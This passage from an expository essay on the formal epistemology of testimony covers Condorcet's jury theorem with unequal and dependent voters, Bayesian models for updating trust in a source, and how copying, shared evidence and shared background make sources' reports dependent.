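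The limit depends entirely on the listener's initial trust, so people can hear the same endless record and still disagree. For a listener with a flat density, the odds stay at 1 to 1. For a suspicious listener, with f(r) = 2(1 − r), the record that gave 4 to 1 in favour gives 4 to 1 against. Standard results show that people's beliefs eventually merge if they know how their signals relate to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study the general problem and show that even very slight uncertainty about that relation can leave people with lasting disagreements.

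### Most sources and the average source

Whether a stranger's report counts for or against a claim depends on whether the average source is better than chance, not on whether most sources are. Suppose 60% of sources have r = 0.55 and 40% have r = 0.1. Most are slightly better than chance, but the rest are wrong nine times in ten, so the average is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37. A stranger's "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59, making the claim less likely. If ten independently drawn strangers all say "yes", a listener who started at even odds ends with odds of about 205 to 1 against the claim.

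Average reliability can also exceed 0.5 when most sources are worse than chance. If 60% of sources have r = 0.45 and 40% have r = 0.9, the average is 0.63, so a stranger's "yes" counts in favour of the claim. In this population, however, hearing more from the same stranger can reverse the verdict. If 55% of a stranger's many reports are "yes", the stranger must have r = 0.45, not 0.9, and the claim must be false.

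To exclude such reversals, the listener needs a stronger assumption than an average reliability above one half. One such assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "tendency to competence", is that a reliability of 0.55 is at least as likely as 0.45, 0.8 at least as likely as 0.2, and so on for every matching pair. In terms of the trust density, f(q) ≥ f(1 − q) whenever q > 1/2. Under this assumption, a long record of mostly "yes" answers never counts against the claim.

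### Condorcet's theorem and unequal voters

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns simple majorities, which ignore any differences in reliability. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list its five assumptions:

- voters choose independently of one another
- they all have the same reliability
- the group decides by simple majority
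- there are exactly two options, one of them correct
- the prior odds are even

For groups of odd size, if the shared reliability is strictly between one half and 1, the chance that the majority is right rises with group size and tends to 1. If the reliability is strictly between 0 and one half, the chance falls with group size and tends to 0. If the reliability is one half, the chance is one half at every group size.

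Independently drawn strangers meet these conditions even though their reliabilities differ, because each has the same chance of being right, the population average, regardless of whether the others are right. In the population that averages 0.56, a majority of 101 strangers is right about 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. In the population that averages 0.37, a majority of 101 is right only about 0.3% of the time, even though most people in that population are better than chance.

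Owen and colleagues extended the limit to groups whose members have fixed, unequal reliabilities, and Boland published a similar result in the same year. The other assumptions stay the same, but only the average reliability has to exceed one half, by a margin that does not shrink to zero as the group grows. This is enough because the expected number of correct votes exceeds n/2 by n(m − 1/2), where n is the size of the group and m is its average reliability. This excess grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at most √n/2, so random variation almost never cancels this excess in a large enough group.

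The same reasoning shows how small the margin m − 1/2 can be. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, proved that the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if √n × (m − 1/2) grows without limit, provided that some fixed share of the voters are neither almost infallible nor almost always wrong. The majority's accuracy may therefore not tend to 1 even if every voter is better than chance. Suppose the i-th voter's reliability is 1/2 + 1/(2i), so the first voter is always right, the second is right 75% of the time, and the third 67%. The later voters are so close to chance that the majority of a huge group is hardly more accurate than a coin flip.

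Owen and colleagues found that if average reliability is exactly one half, a large group's accuracy can be anywhere from 39% to 61%, depending on how reliability is distributed among its members. Accuracy is highest when ability is concentrated in a bare majority. For example, if 51 of 101 voters are each right 99% of the time and the other 50 are always wrong, the group is right only when all 51 are, which happens about 60% of the time. Larger groups built in the same way approach the 61% limit.

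The average can also mislead in small groups. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with reliabilities 1, 0.28 and 0.28. They average 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time, because a correct majority needs at least one of the two weak voters to be right. With reliabilities 0.72, 0.72 and 0, the average is 0.48 and the majority is right 52% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state in *More, better or different?* that an unequal group with an average above one half always does at least as well as an equal group with the same average. The first trio is a counterexample, since the majority of three voters at 0.52 would be right 53% of the time. Owen and colleagues' calculations imply that the statement holds for trios whose average exceeds 0.625.

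When voters differ in reliability, larger groups are also not guaranteed to do better, because adding weak voters to a strong one can make a simple majority less accurate. Log-odds weights avoid this loss only if the listener knows how reliable each voter is.

Dependence is a more serious problem for the theorem. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give a condition that applies to dependent voters too. It uses the average distance between the share of correct votes in a large group and its expected value. The majority's accuracy can tend to 1 only if the average reliability exceeds one half by at least half this distance. For strips from one maker, the share of correct results settles at 0.8 or 0.2, and its expected value is 0.56. The average distance is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.288, so the average reliability would have to be at least 0.644. It is only 0.56, so the theorem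 fails, as the ceiling of 60% implies.

### Uncertainty about the population

So far the listener has known the population's average reliability. In practice they rarely do, and they can't determine it from a large vote alone. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, its average reliability must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. They think narrowing the possibilities to two helps considerably, but the listener still has to decide which is right.

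Uncertainty about the population's average reliability therefore also limits how much the listener can learn from agreement. Suppose the listener gives a 90% chance to an average of 0.56 and a 10% chance to an average of 0.44. Ten unanimous strangers now raise even odds to 5 to 1, instead of the 11 to 1 they would reach if the average were known to be 0.56, and no number of strangers can raise them above 9 to 1. This limit holds even if the strangers have never met or shared any evidence, because the same uncertainty about the average applies to all of them.

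Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, argues that a listener should not presume that voters' average reliability is above one half. He models each voter's reliability as an independent draw from a distribution. If the distribution's mean is above one half, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 with probability 1, and if the mean is below one half, the majority is almost certain to be wrong in the limit. If the mean is exactly one half, the majority's accuracy almost surely does not tend to 1, even if a fixed share of the voters are infallible. He thinks a listener with no evidence about the voters should treat reliability and anti-reliability symmetrically, which puts the mean at one half, so the listener needs evidence of competence to invoke the theorem.

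His symmetrical starting point is not fully neutral, because drawing every voter independently from one known distribution assumes that the listener is already sure the population's average reliability is one half. A listener who knew nothing about the voters' reliability would be unsure about the average too. Romaniega Sancho notes that if all voters share one unknown reliability, and every value is equally likely, the theorem holds with probability one half. Still, he is right that the theorem cannot establish its own premise, so the listener needs some other reason to think that the average is above one half.

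### Reasons to presume that testimony is better than chance

One argument is that people keep asking each other questions, which suggests that the answers are usually better than chance. If answers were unrelated to the truth, listeners would gain nothing from them and would stop paying attention. If answers were consistently false, listeners would learn to reverse them, and "yes" would soon come to mean "no".

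In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued against David Hume's view that we trust what people say because we have found that it usually matches the facts. He said that nobody has personally checked nearly enough reports to find this, and that most of what we call checking relies on other people's word. He also imagined a community of Martians whose statements bear no relation to the facts. A visitor could never work out what their words meant, and so would have no grounds for treating their sounds as reports. If Coady is right, testimony can exist only where reports broadly match the facts, and trust is the reasonable default.

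Romaniega Sancho doubts that anti-reliable people often correct themselves by reversing their own judgements. They would have to know that they do worse than chance, whereas calibration experiments typically find that people overestimate their chance of being right. They would also have to be willing to assert the opposite of what they believe.

These arguments don't establish how far the average is above one half. An average of 0.51 is better than chance, but ten agreeing strangers would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. The arguments are also about testimony as a whole, most of which concerns everyday matters such as bus times. Suppose people have r = 0.9 on nine questions in ten and r = 0.3 on the rest, which are contested. The overall average is 0.84, so a listener who applies it everywhere will treat a stranger's word on a contested question as 5 to 1 in favour, when it is 7 to 3 against.

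Contested questions may well be of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are plausibly right more often than wrong over all questions, but probably not over some narrower classes, such as criminal cases where the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Questions often stay contested because the most accessible evidence is misleading, and it tends to mislead many people in the same way. Asking more people then helps little, as with buying more strips from one maker. So Coady's default seems reasonable for ordinary questions, but a listener should estimate expected trust separately for each kind of question, and give less weight to agreement when the errors are likely to be shared.

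Motivated speakers pose a different problem, because their motives usually push them towards one answer whether or not it is true. A dishonest car dealer who calls every car sound is uninformative rather than anti-reliable, like the forecaster who says "calm" every day. Suppose 60% of dealers are honest and right 90% of the time about either kind of car, while the other 40% call every car sound. The probability that a dealer calls a car sound is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94 if the car is sound and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46 if it is faulty. A report of "sound" therefore multiplies the odds that the car is sound by only about 2. A report of a fault multiplies the odds of a fault by 9, the same as if every dealer were honest, because only honest dealers report faults.

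## Learning reliability from a source's own reports

A source's report can change a listener's trust in the source as well as their belief in the claim. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who reads a post by a distant acquaintance saying that childhood vaccination causes autism. Anna is fairly sure that it does not. If she had some trust in the acquaintance, she should now find the claim slightly more probable and trust the acquaintance less.

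Anna is using expectation-based updating, which means revising trust in a source by comparing its reports with what the listener already believes. The alternative, outcome-based updating, compares past reports with known outcomes. For example, a laboratory can measure the reliability of a pregnancy test by waiting to see who turns out to be pregnant. Outcome-based updating is more secure but often unavailable. As Merdes (2018) notes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a criminal court usually has to judge a witness without definite evidence of what happened.

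The two leading models of expectation-based updating come from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* and a 2011 paper by Erik Olsson. In both models, before any report comes in, the source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true.

### Bovens and Hartmann's model

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser. A randomiser says "yes" with probability a, whatever the truth. Let h be the listener's probability for the claim and p their probability that the source is reliable. After a "yes", these become

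new h = h(p + (1 − p)a) / (hp + (1 − p)a)

new p = hp / (hp + (1 − p)a).

The denominator is the overall probability that the source says "yes". This happens if the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability hp, or if the source is a randomiser and says "yes", which has probability (1 − p)a.

A "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by 1 + p/((1 − p)a), and multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h/a. Trust in the source therefore rises only if h is greater than a, meaning that the listener already thought the claim more probable than a "yes" from a randomiser. Suppose storms come one day in ten, so h = 0.1, with p = 0.6 and a = 0.5. When the source predicts a storm, the probability of a storm rises from 0.1 to 0.31, while the probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.23.

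The parameter a lets the model represent a source that leans towards one answer. If a = 0.9 and p is still 0.6, a "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by only 2.7, because the source would probably have said "yes" anyway. A "no" divides them by 16.

Few real sources are perfect or answer at random. Merdes and colleagues defend the randomiser as a way to represent ignorance, since a listener usually has no idea how an unreliable stranger arrives at an answer. For a single report, the model can also give the same result as partial reliability. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, one report has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as a report from a source known to have r = 0.8.

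The imitation fails when the same source reports several times. If the source says "yes" and then "no" to the same question, it can't be perfectly reliable, so the listener must conclude that it is a randomiser and return to their original belief in the claim. A source that is right 80% of the time, and investigates afresh each time, has an 89% chance of contradicting itself within ten reports. The listener would then disregard all ten, even if eight of them agreed.

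### Olsson's model

Olsson's listener has a trust density τ over every reliability from 0 to 1, with expected trust m. After a "yes", the listener's belief and trust become

new h = mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

new τ(r) = τ(r) × (rh + (1 − r)(1 − h)) / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)).

The first equation is Bayes' rule for a source of known reliability m. In the second, rh + (1 − r)(1 − h) is the probability that a source of reliability r would say "yes", given the listener's current belief. If h is above one half, this is larger for higher values of r, so a "yes" raises trust. If h is below one half, a "yes" lowers it. If v is the variance of the trust distribution, the new expected trust is

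m + (2h − 1)v / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)).

A report therefore changes expected trust most when the listener has a strong opinion about the claim and little idea how reliable the source is. For example, with a trust density of 2r, m is 2/3 and v is 1/18. If storms occur one day in ten and this listener hears a storm forecast, their probability of a storm rises from 0.1 to 0.18 and their expected trust falls from 0.67 to 0.55.

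Unlike Bovens and Hartmann's model, Olsson's can represent a source that is right 80% of the time, or one that is usually wrong. If expected trust falls below one half, the listener treats the source's reports as evidence for the opposite. This is useful if the source is anti-reliable, but a listener with a mistaken opinion can also come to treat an honest source as a liar. Olsson's model has no counterpart to Bovens and Hartmann's parameter a, because it assumes that each source is equally likely to err whether the claim is true or false.

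When a = 0.5, Bovens and Hartmann's model is equivalent to a trust distribution with only two possible reliabilities, 1 and 0.5. If reliability 1 has probability 1/3, the distribution has mean 2/3 and variance 1/18, the same as the density 2r. Listeners with these two distributions then respond to a first report in the same way and differ only from the second report onwards.

Noor and Yang (2026) propose a newer model of similar form in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. A listener has been told how often a source gives each report in each state of the world, but is not sure this is true. The listener mixes the stated probabilities with those of an alternative, and the report shifts weight towards whichever made it more likely. This explains why a surprising message can arouse suspicion, as when a work acquaintance emails to ask for money. Suppose the listener has 80% trust in the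 stated probabilities, and the alternative is a source that gives the report half the time regardless of the truth. If the stated probabilities of the report are 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, the listener's likelihood ratio is 2.8. If they are 0.008 and 0.002, the stated ratio is still 4 to 1, but the listener's ratio is only 1.05, because such a rare report almost certainly came from the alternative. Noor and Yang prove that a listener must reason this way if the listener satisfies all of their axioms of Bayesian updating except the one that makes only the ratio of the stated probabilities matter. Their theorem covers a single report, so it doesn't settle how to handle a series.

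### Joint and stepwise updating

These models can be applied to a series of reports from one source either jointly or stepwise. Joint updating calculates the probability of the whole series under each combination of claim and reliability. Stepwise updating applies the equations to one report at a time, using the resulting belief and trust as the starting points for the next. Merdes and colleagues observe that philosophers have generally used Bovens and Hartmann's model jointly, while Olsson's simulations work stepwise because joint updating would take too much computation in a large network.

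The two methods give very different answers. The table shows the odds of a claim after every report from one source is "yes", for a listener who starts at even odds with trust density 2r. The middle column is instead for a listener who keeps trust fixed at 2/3 and treats the reports as independent.

| "Yes" reports | Joint updating | Fixed trust | Stepwise updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
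| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 1.5 million |

The methods diverge at the second report. After the first "yes", the listener's expected trust is still 2/3, because at even odds a "yes" is no more likely from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. But the claim and the source's reliability are no longer independent. The source's expected reliability is now 3/4 if the claim is true, since the source was right, and 1/2 if the claim is false, since it was wrong. A second "yes" therefore has a probability of 3/4 if the claim is true and 1/2 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds from 2 to 3. The stepwise listener remembers only the average of 2/3, so they give the second "yes" a likelihood ratio of 2, as if it came from a new source.

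Stepwise updating makes another error at the third report. By then the listener thinks the claim is probably true, so the second "yes" has raised their expected trust in the source to 0.7. The third "yes" then multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Belief in the claim has increased trust in the source, which now increases belief in the claim, although nothing outside the source's own reports supports either. From the third report onwards, each "yes" counts for more than the last, whereas under joint updating each further "yes" counts for less, with likelihood ratios of 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on.

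Stepwise updating also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose a source says "yes" five times and then "no" five times. Joint updating gives even odds because the record is balanced, but the stepwise listener ends at nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the claim. The first five reports raise the odds to 107 to 1 and expected trust to 0.83. The first "no" lowers the odds sharply, but each "no" contradicts what the listener believes and so lowers trust. By the fifth "no", expected trust is only 0.52, so the report has almost no effect. If the order were reversed, the listener would end at nearly 4 to 1 against the claim.

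A listener can process reports one at a time and still get the joint answer by keeping two trust distributions, one for the case where the claim is true and one for the case where it is false. Stepwise updating goes wrong because it merges the two distributions into one after every report. Joint updating is therefore more realistic than Merdes and colleagues suggest, since they think a real listener would have to remember every report and recalculate from the start each time. With the density 2r, the listener only needs to count the "yes" and "no" reports. After k "yes" reports, the next "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (k + 2)/(k + 1), and after m "no" reports, the next "no" multiplies them by (m + 1)/(m + 2).

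### How well trust-updating agents do

The stepwise method might still be a good rule of thumb. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested it with simulated agents who began with the trust density 2r and each received ten reports from one source. The simulations covered 21 true reliabilities from 0 to 1 and 21 base rates (the proportion of runs in which the claim was true), with 1,000 runs for each combination. For comparison, some agents kept their trust fixed at 0.66 and others knew the source's true reliability. Merdes and colleagues later added agents who used a stepwise version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

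When the agents started at even odds, updating trust brought almost no benefit. All three kinds of agent who did not know the source's reliability had similar Brier scores. With sources that were better than chance, Olsson's agents did slightly worse than the agents with fixed trust. With anti-reliable sources, all three kinds did badly. Olsson's agents can represent anti-reliability, but they didn't detect it because they began by mildly trusting the source. When it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, they believed the answer and trusted the source more.

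Any other way of updating that avoided this failure would have failed on reliable sources, because at even odds any run of reports fits r = 0.2 as well as r = 0.8. So the results for anti-reliable sources don't show a special defect in either model. Updating trust also did not help with reliable sources, which is more damaging.

Knowing the base rate breaks this symmetry. In a second set of simulations, the agents started from the true base rate instead of even odds. When the base rate was close to 0 or 1, the expected trust of Olsson's agents came close to the source's true reliability, even for anti-reliable sources, and with those sources these agents were noticeably more accurate than the others. But Olsson's agents still made large errors over much of the range, and they did worse than agents with fixed trust when the source was highly reliable and the base rate extreme.

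The same mechanism can both help and harm. Suppose 95% of claims of a certain kind are true, and a source says "no" to one of them three times. A stepwise listener who begins with the density 2r lowers their expected trust from 0.67 to 0.52 after the first "no", and to 0.43 after the second. They now regard the source as anti-reliable, so the third "no" makes the claim more probable. This is correct if the source is anti-reliable, but if the source is reliable and the claim is among the 5% that are false, the listener is dismissing good evidence. Merdes and colleagues found that at extreme base rates the agents relied so heavily on their expectations that they practically ignored the reports. Merdes concludes from the simulations that expectation-based updating can beat a fixed guess only if the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough.

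Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, followed groups of 50 agents over 50 rounds, and the claim was always true. They compared isolated agents with agents who could tell their neighbours what they believed. Among isolated agents, those who updated their trust ended slightly more confident in the truth than those who did not. This is weak evidence about the long run, because each agent had only a 10% chance of receiving new evidence in each round and so received about five reports in all.

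Among agents who communicated, those who updated their trust did clearly better at first. When the sources of evidence had r = 0.66, however, the agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some groups of updaters had split into lasting opposed camps. Von Sydow and colleagues expect isolated agents with fixed trust to do best eventually, since any source that is better than chance will in time lead them to the truth. This prediction is based on theory, and they did not simulate it. They also note that they compared average beliefs, and that the agents that led early would have done less well on Brier scores because their beliefs varied more. The three authors did not fully agree on how to interpret the results.

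### A dilemma about initial trust

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither method is satisfactory. Stepwise updating gives evidence the wrong weight, and its result depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. Joint updating avoids both problems, but it makes the listener's initial trust in the source decisive. The effect of that trust does not fade as evidence accumulates, unlike the effect of an initial belief in a claim, which usually does.

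They add that a joint listener doesn't really learn about reliability, since the final belief would be the same if all the reports had arrived at once. That seems wrong. The second "yes" counts for 1.5 instead of 2 because the first has taught the listener something about how reliable the source would be in each case. What the listener learns also applies to other questions. If the listener later finds out that the claim was true, they already know how much to trust the source next time.

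Their main point about initial trust holds, and the problem can also arise with several sources or when people start with the same opinion. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) describes fully Bayesian agents who share the same prior and still end up disagreeing, because they cannot tell noise in a message from a difference in the original evidence. In both cases the reports fit more than one explanation, and the listener needs another kind of information, not better arithmetic, to choose between them.

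### Adding a third type of source

One possible repair is to add a systematic liar to Bovens and Hartmann's two types. Merdes and colleagues mention this extension but doubt that it would help, and a simple calculation supports their doubt. Suppose the listener thinks a source has a 50% chance of being perfectly reliable, a 30% chance of being a randomiser with a = 0.5, and a 20% chance of being a liar who is always wrong. One "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.65/0.35, or 1.9. Further unanimous reports rule out the randomiser but not the liar, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 50/20, or 2.5.

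### Checking a few answers

A few known outcomes help much more. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule, as part of a test for language models, for combining a source's checked record with its reports on an open question. If the trust density is proportional to r^(α − 1) × (1 − r)^(β − 1), a beta distribution, each right answer in the checked record adds one to α and each wrong answer adds one to β. The listener then updates beliefs about the source's reliability and the open question together. After k "yes" reports on the open question, the next "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by (α + k)/(β + k).

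The density 2r corresponds to α = 2 and β = 1. Without any checks, ten unanimous "yes" reports give this listener odds of 11 to 1 in favour of the claim. Suppose the listener first checks five of the source's answers to other questions and finds one right and four wrong. Then α = 3 and β = 5, and the same ten reports give odds of 15 to 1 against the claim. In the hundreds of thousands of simulated runs with unchecked sources, the agents never had the results of such checks.

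Von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based updating treats the final outcome as certain, and that this certainty also needs a justification. For example, nobody directly observes a pregnancy in its first weeks, and people infer it later from other signs. The researchers accept that distinguishing a doubtful test from a later, well-established outcome is still useful in practice. A bigger problem is that the answers a listener can check may be unlike the ones they cannot, so a newspaper that reports football scores accurately may still be unreliable about the causes of inflation.

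The listener does not have to know the outcome for certain, however. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, model a listener who receives either the right answer after each report or only a noisy indication of it. Their imaginary news stations each have five experts who endorse a blue or a green policy. For each station, the listener separately learns how often the experts endorse blue when blue is better and how often they endorse green when green is better. The model therefore covers slanted sources as well as helpful, random and anti-reliable ones. At one slanted station, the experts endorse blue 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is not. If only three of the five endorse blue, the odds are about 4 to 1 that green is better, because more experts would usually have endorsed blue if it were better.

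Schulz and colleagues' listener can learn the two figures by keeping separate counts when feedback is certain. If feedback is noisy, the listener can still learn them but has to keep a joint distribution over both. Schulz and colleagues say that this kind of learning needs at least some feedback or additional knowledge.

### Using one's own judgement as the yardstick

The listener's own opinion is the most readily available noisy indication of the right answer. Suppose a listener's hunches are right 55% of the time, independently of the source's errors. The listener will agree with a perfect source on 55% of questions, with a source that answers at random on 50%, and with a source that is always wrong on 45%. Over enough questions, the listener can therefore estimate the source's reliability from the rate of agreement, even though each hunch is barely better than chance. But the rate differs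 by only ten percentage points between a source that is always wrong and one that is always right, so small biases cause large errors. If a shared leaning makes the listener and the source agree two percentage points more often than their accuracy alone would, the listener will overestimate the source's reliability by 0.2.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model this effect in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. Their agents consider a long series of political questions, such as how well masks stop disease or how much fraud an election involved. Because the answers are quantities, a source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position, after removing any correlation between that position and the truth. The agents never learn the true answers, so they judge sources by comparing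 reports with their own reasoning, which they know is inaccurate but wrongly believe is unbiased.

Let a be the accuracy of an agent's reasoning and b its bias, and let α and β now be the accuracy and bias of a source. The correlation between the agent's conclusions and the source's reports is aα + bβ. An agent who assumes that b = 0 will attribute all of this to the source's accuracy, and divide by a to estimate it. The agent's trust in the source is therefore

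α + bβ/a.

The second term is the error. It can be large even if b is small, because the agent divides by the accuracy of their own reasoning, which may also be small.

Suppose a = 0.2, and b is 0.1 for a conservative agent and −0.1 for a liberal one. Both agents correctly estimate a neutral source's accuracy at 0.7. A conservative source and a liberal source each have an accuracy of 0.5, with biases of 0.5 and −0.5. The conservative agent's trust is 0.75 in the conservative source and 0.25 in the liberal one, and the liberal agent's trust is the reverse. Each agent therefore trusts the source on their own side more than the neutral source, which is more accurate. If the agents can also see which position on each question is the conservative one, the conservative agent comes to believe that the truth has a correlation of 0.5 with conservative positions, although the real correlation is zero.

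Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly, and neither is trying to protect an opinion. Their only mistake is to be certain that their own reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues support this assumption with psychological evidence that people underestimate their own biases, and show that the results still hold if agents allow for a small bias. Agents who are also unsure how accurate their reasoning is may become overconfident, because they see their conclusions match the sources and the party line better than they should and infer that their own judgement must be good.

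Exposure to more varied sources may not reduce disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues find that agents who see every source can disagree as much as agents who see only the one they trust most, because each agent judges all the sources by the same biased standard. But agents still need some standard. If they have no strong faith in any source of truth, including their own reasoning, they can never rule out that a given source is perfectly accurate, unrelated to the truth, or exactly wrong.

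## Kinds of dependence between sources

Suppose two doctors tell a patient that they have a disease. How much the second opinion adds depends on how the doctors came to agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that one doctor may have passed their view to the other, both may have used the same test results, or both may have had similar training. Any of these can make the doctors' reports correlated, but a listener should respond differently to each kind of dependence.

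### Copying, shared evidence and shared background

Each form of dependence has its own arrows in a Bayesian network:

- Copying or consulting: the disease sends an arrow to each doctor's report, and another arrow runs from Doctor A's report to Doctor B's.
- Shared evidence: an arrow runs from the disease to a test result, and arrows run from the test result to both reports.
- Shared background: the disease sends an arrow to each report, and so does some other factor that affects how well both doctors do, such as whether a diagnostic rule they both learned suits this patient. Their reliabilities then rise and fall together.

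The friends who repeated one radio forecast had shared evidence, and the water-testing strips with the same colour key had a shared background.

Three imaginary hospitals show how the same correlation can arise in each way. In all three, half the patients have the disease and every doctor is right 80% of the time. In the copying hospital, Doctor A orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Doctor B copies that diagnosis for seven patients in sixteen, and otherwise orders fresh tests and decides alone. In the scan hospital, both doctors read the same scan. The scan is right for seven patients in eight, and each doctor separately reads it correctly nine times in ten. In the training hospital, each doctor orders separate tests, but both interpret them by a rule they learned from the same teacher. The rule works for seven patients in eight, and each doctor is then right nine times in ten. For the remaining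 patients the rule misleads both doctors, and each is right only one time in ten.

In all three hospitals, both doctors are right for 71% of patients, both are wrong for 11%, and they disagree for the other 18%. Independent doctors with the same reliability would both be right for 64% and both wrong for 4%. Someone who had only the diagnoses and the true outcomes could see that the doctors were dependent but could not tell which hospital they worked in. If both doctors report the disease, the odds that the patient has it are 71 to 11 in every hospital, or about 6.5 to 1.

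If the listener learns that Doctor A used another patient's test results, Doctor A's report becomes worthless in every hospital, but the value of Doctor B's report varies by hospital.

| Hospital | Where Doctor B's report came from | Odds of disease after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Doctor A's report or fresh tests | 1.6 to 1 |
| Scan | the same wrong patient's scan | 1 to 1 |
| Training | separate tests on the right patient | 4 to 1 |

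Each kind of dependence also needs a different remedy. If Doctor B copies Doctor A, the hospital should keep A's diagnosis from B until both have reported. If both doctors rely on the same scan, the hospital needs a second scan. If they share the same training, it needs a doctor who trained elsewhere. A second scan would help little in that case, because both doctors would misread it in the same way.

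Learning about the common cause also has different effects in the two cases. A listener who sees the correct reading of the scan can learn nothing more about the disease from either doctor, since everything they know about it came through that reading. In the training hospital, a listener who learns that the rule suits this patient should give both doctors' reports more weight, because each doctor now has r = 0.9 and they err independently.

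The hospitals differ again as more doctors are added. Suppose each new doctor in the copying hospital also copies Doctor A on seven occasions in sixteen. The handbook chapter *Jury theorems* gives a result by Boland and colleagues for voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader. If voters have reliability r before they hear the leader, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right only if each voter follows the leader with probability below 1 − 1/(2r). At r = 0.8 the limit is six in sixteen, so the doctors in this hospital copy slightly too often. Whenever Doctor A is wrong, most of the others will be wrong too, so a huge panel is right only 80% of the time. With copying just below the limit, the panel's accuracy would approach 100%. In the scan and training hospitals, accuracy approaches 87.5%, the share of patients for whom the scan or the rule is right.

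### Why independence given the truth usually fails

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that people's opinions are seldom independent given the truth, even when they never communicate. The argument starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two things do not affect each other, any correlation between them disappears once we fix all their common causes. Fixing the truth is therefore enough to make the opinions independent if the truth is their only common cause. But opinions on the same question usually have other common causes too.

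One of their examples is the weather during a trial. Suppose sunshine makes jurors think better of the defendant. Even if we know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote of "innocent" makes it more likely that the day is sunny, and so more likely that the next juror will vote the same way. Shared evidence has the same effect. Jurors mostly learn about the crime through the same fingerprints and witnesses, so if this evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

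Fixing all the common causes would remove these correlations, but it is not always enough for a jury theorem, which needs the jurors to be right or wrong independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a poisoning case in which jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase affects the jurors' opinions and made the murder easier to commit, but the murder has no effect on their opinions. Once we fix the purchase, the jurors' opinions are independent of one another, but whether they are right is still correlated, because two jurors who both say "guilty" are either both right or both wrong.

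Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore propose fixing both the truth and all the common causes, which together they call the decision problem. Under their condition, problem-conditional independence, one person's opinion gives no further information about another's once the decision problem is fixed. In the scan hospital, the decision problem includes the patient's true condition and what the scan shows. If the scan is wrong, each doctor has a 10% chance of being right, whatever the other says.

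They prove that this condition holds if the opinions do not affect one another and the truth is not itself a joint result of the opinions or of their separate causes. A prediction of a bank run violates the second requirement if it helps cause the run. The second requirement also fails when two agents each watch one of two suspects, who will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Suppose we know that the suspects did not meet, but the first agent thinks they did. Then the first suspect presumably left home and the second stayed in, so the second agent probably thinks they did not meet. Two opinions that were independent become correlated once we know the truth.

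The theorem therefore covers shared evidence and shared background but not copying, which breaks the first requirement. The handbook chapter treats discussion among jurors as adding to their common evidence, which becomes part of the decision problem. This works if the jurors discuss the evidence and then judge it for themselves, but not if some adopt another juror's verdict.

By this argument, exact independence is rare, but departures from it can be small. Sunshine may hardly affect a verdict, while a forged document that every juror reads may decide it. Even with problem-conditional independence, a listener cannot multiply likelihood ratios as before, because the listener seldom knows whether the shared evidence is misleading. The listener has to average over both possibilities, which makes the sources' reports correlated again.

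### The tension between independence and competence

Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be independent and competent, meaning more often right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that no single way of describing the situation makes both assumptions plausible. Over all criminal trials, a juror is probably right more often than wrong, but jurors' errors are correlated because some trials have misleading evidence. We can remove the correlation only by considering one trial at a time, and in some trials the jurors are not competent. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording, nearly all jurors who see it will be wrong. Their errors will be independent given that trial, but a larger jury will be even more likely to convict.

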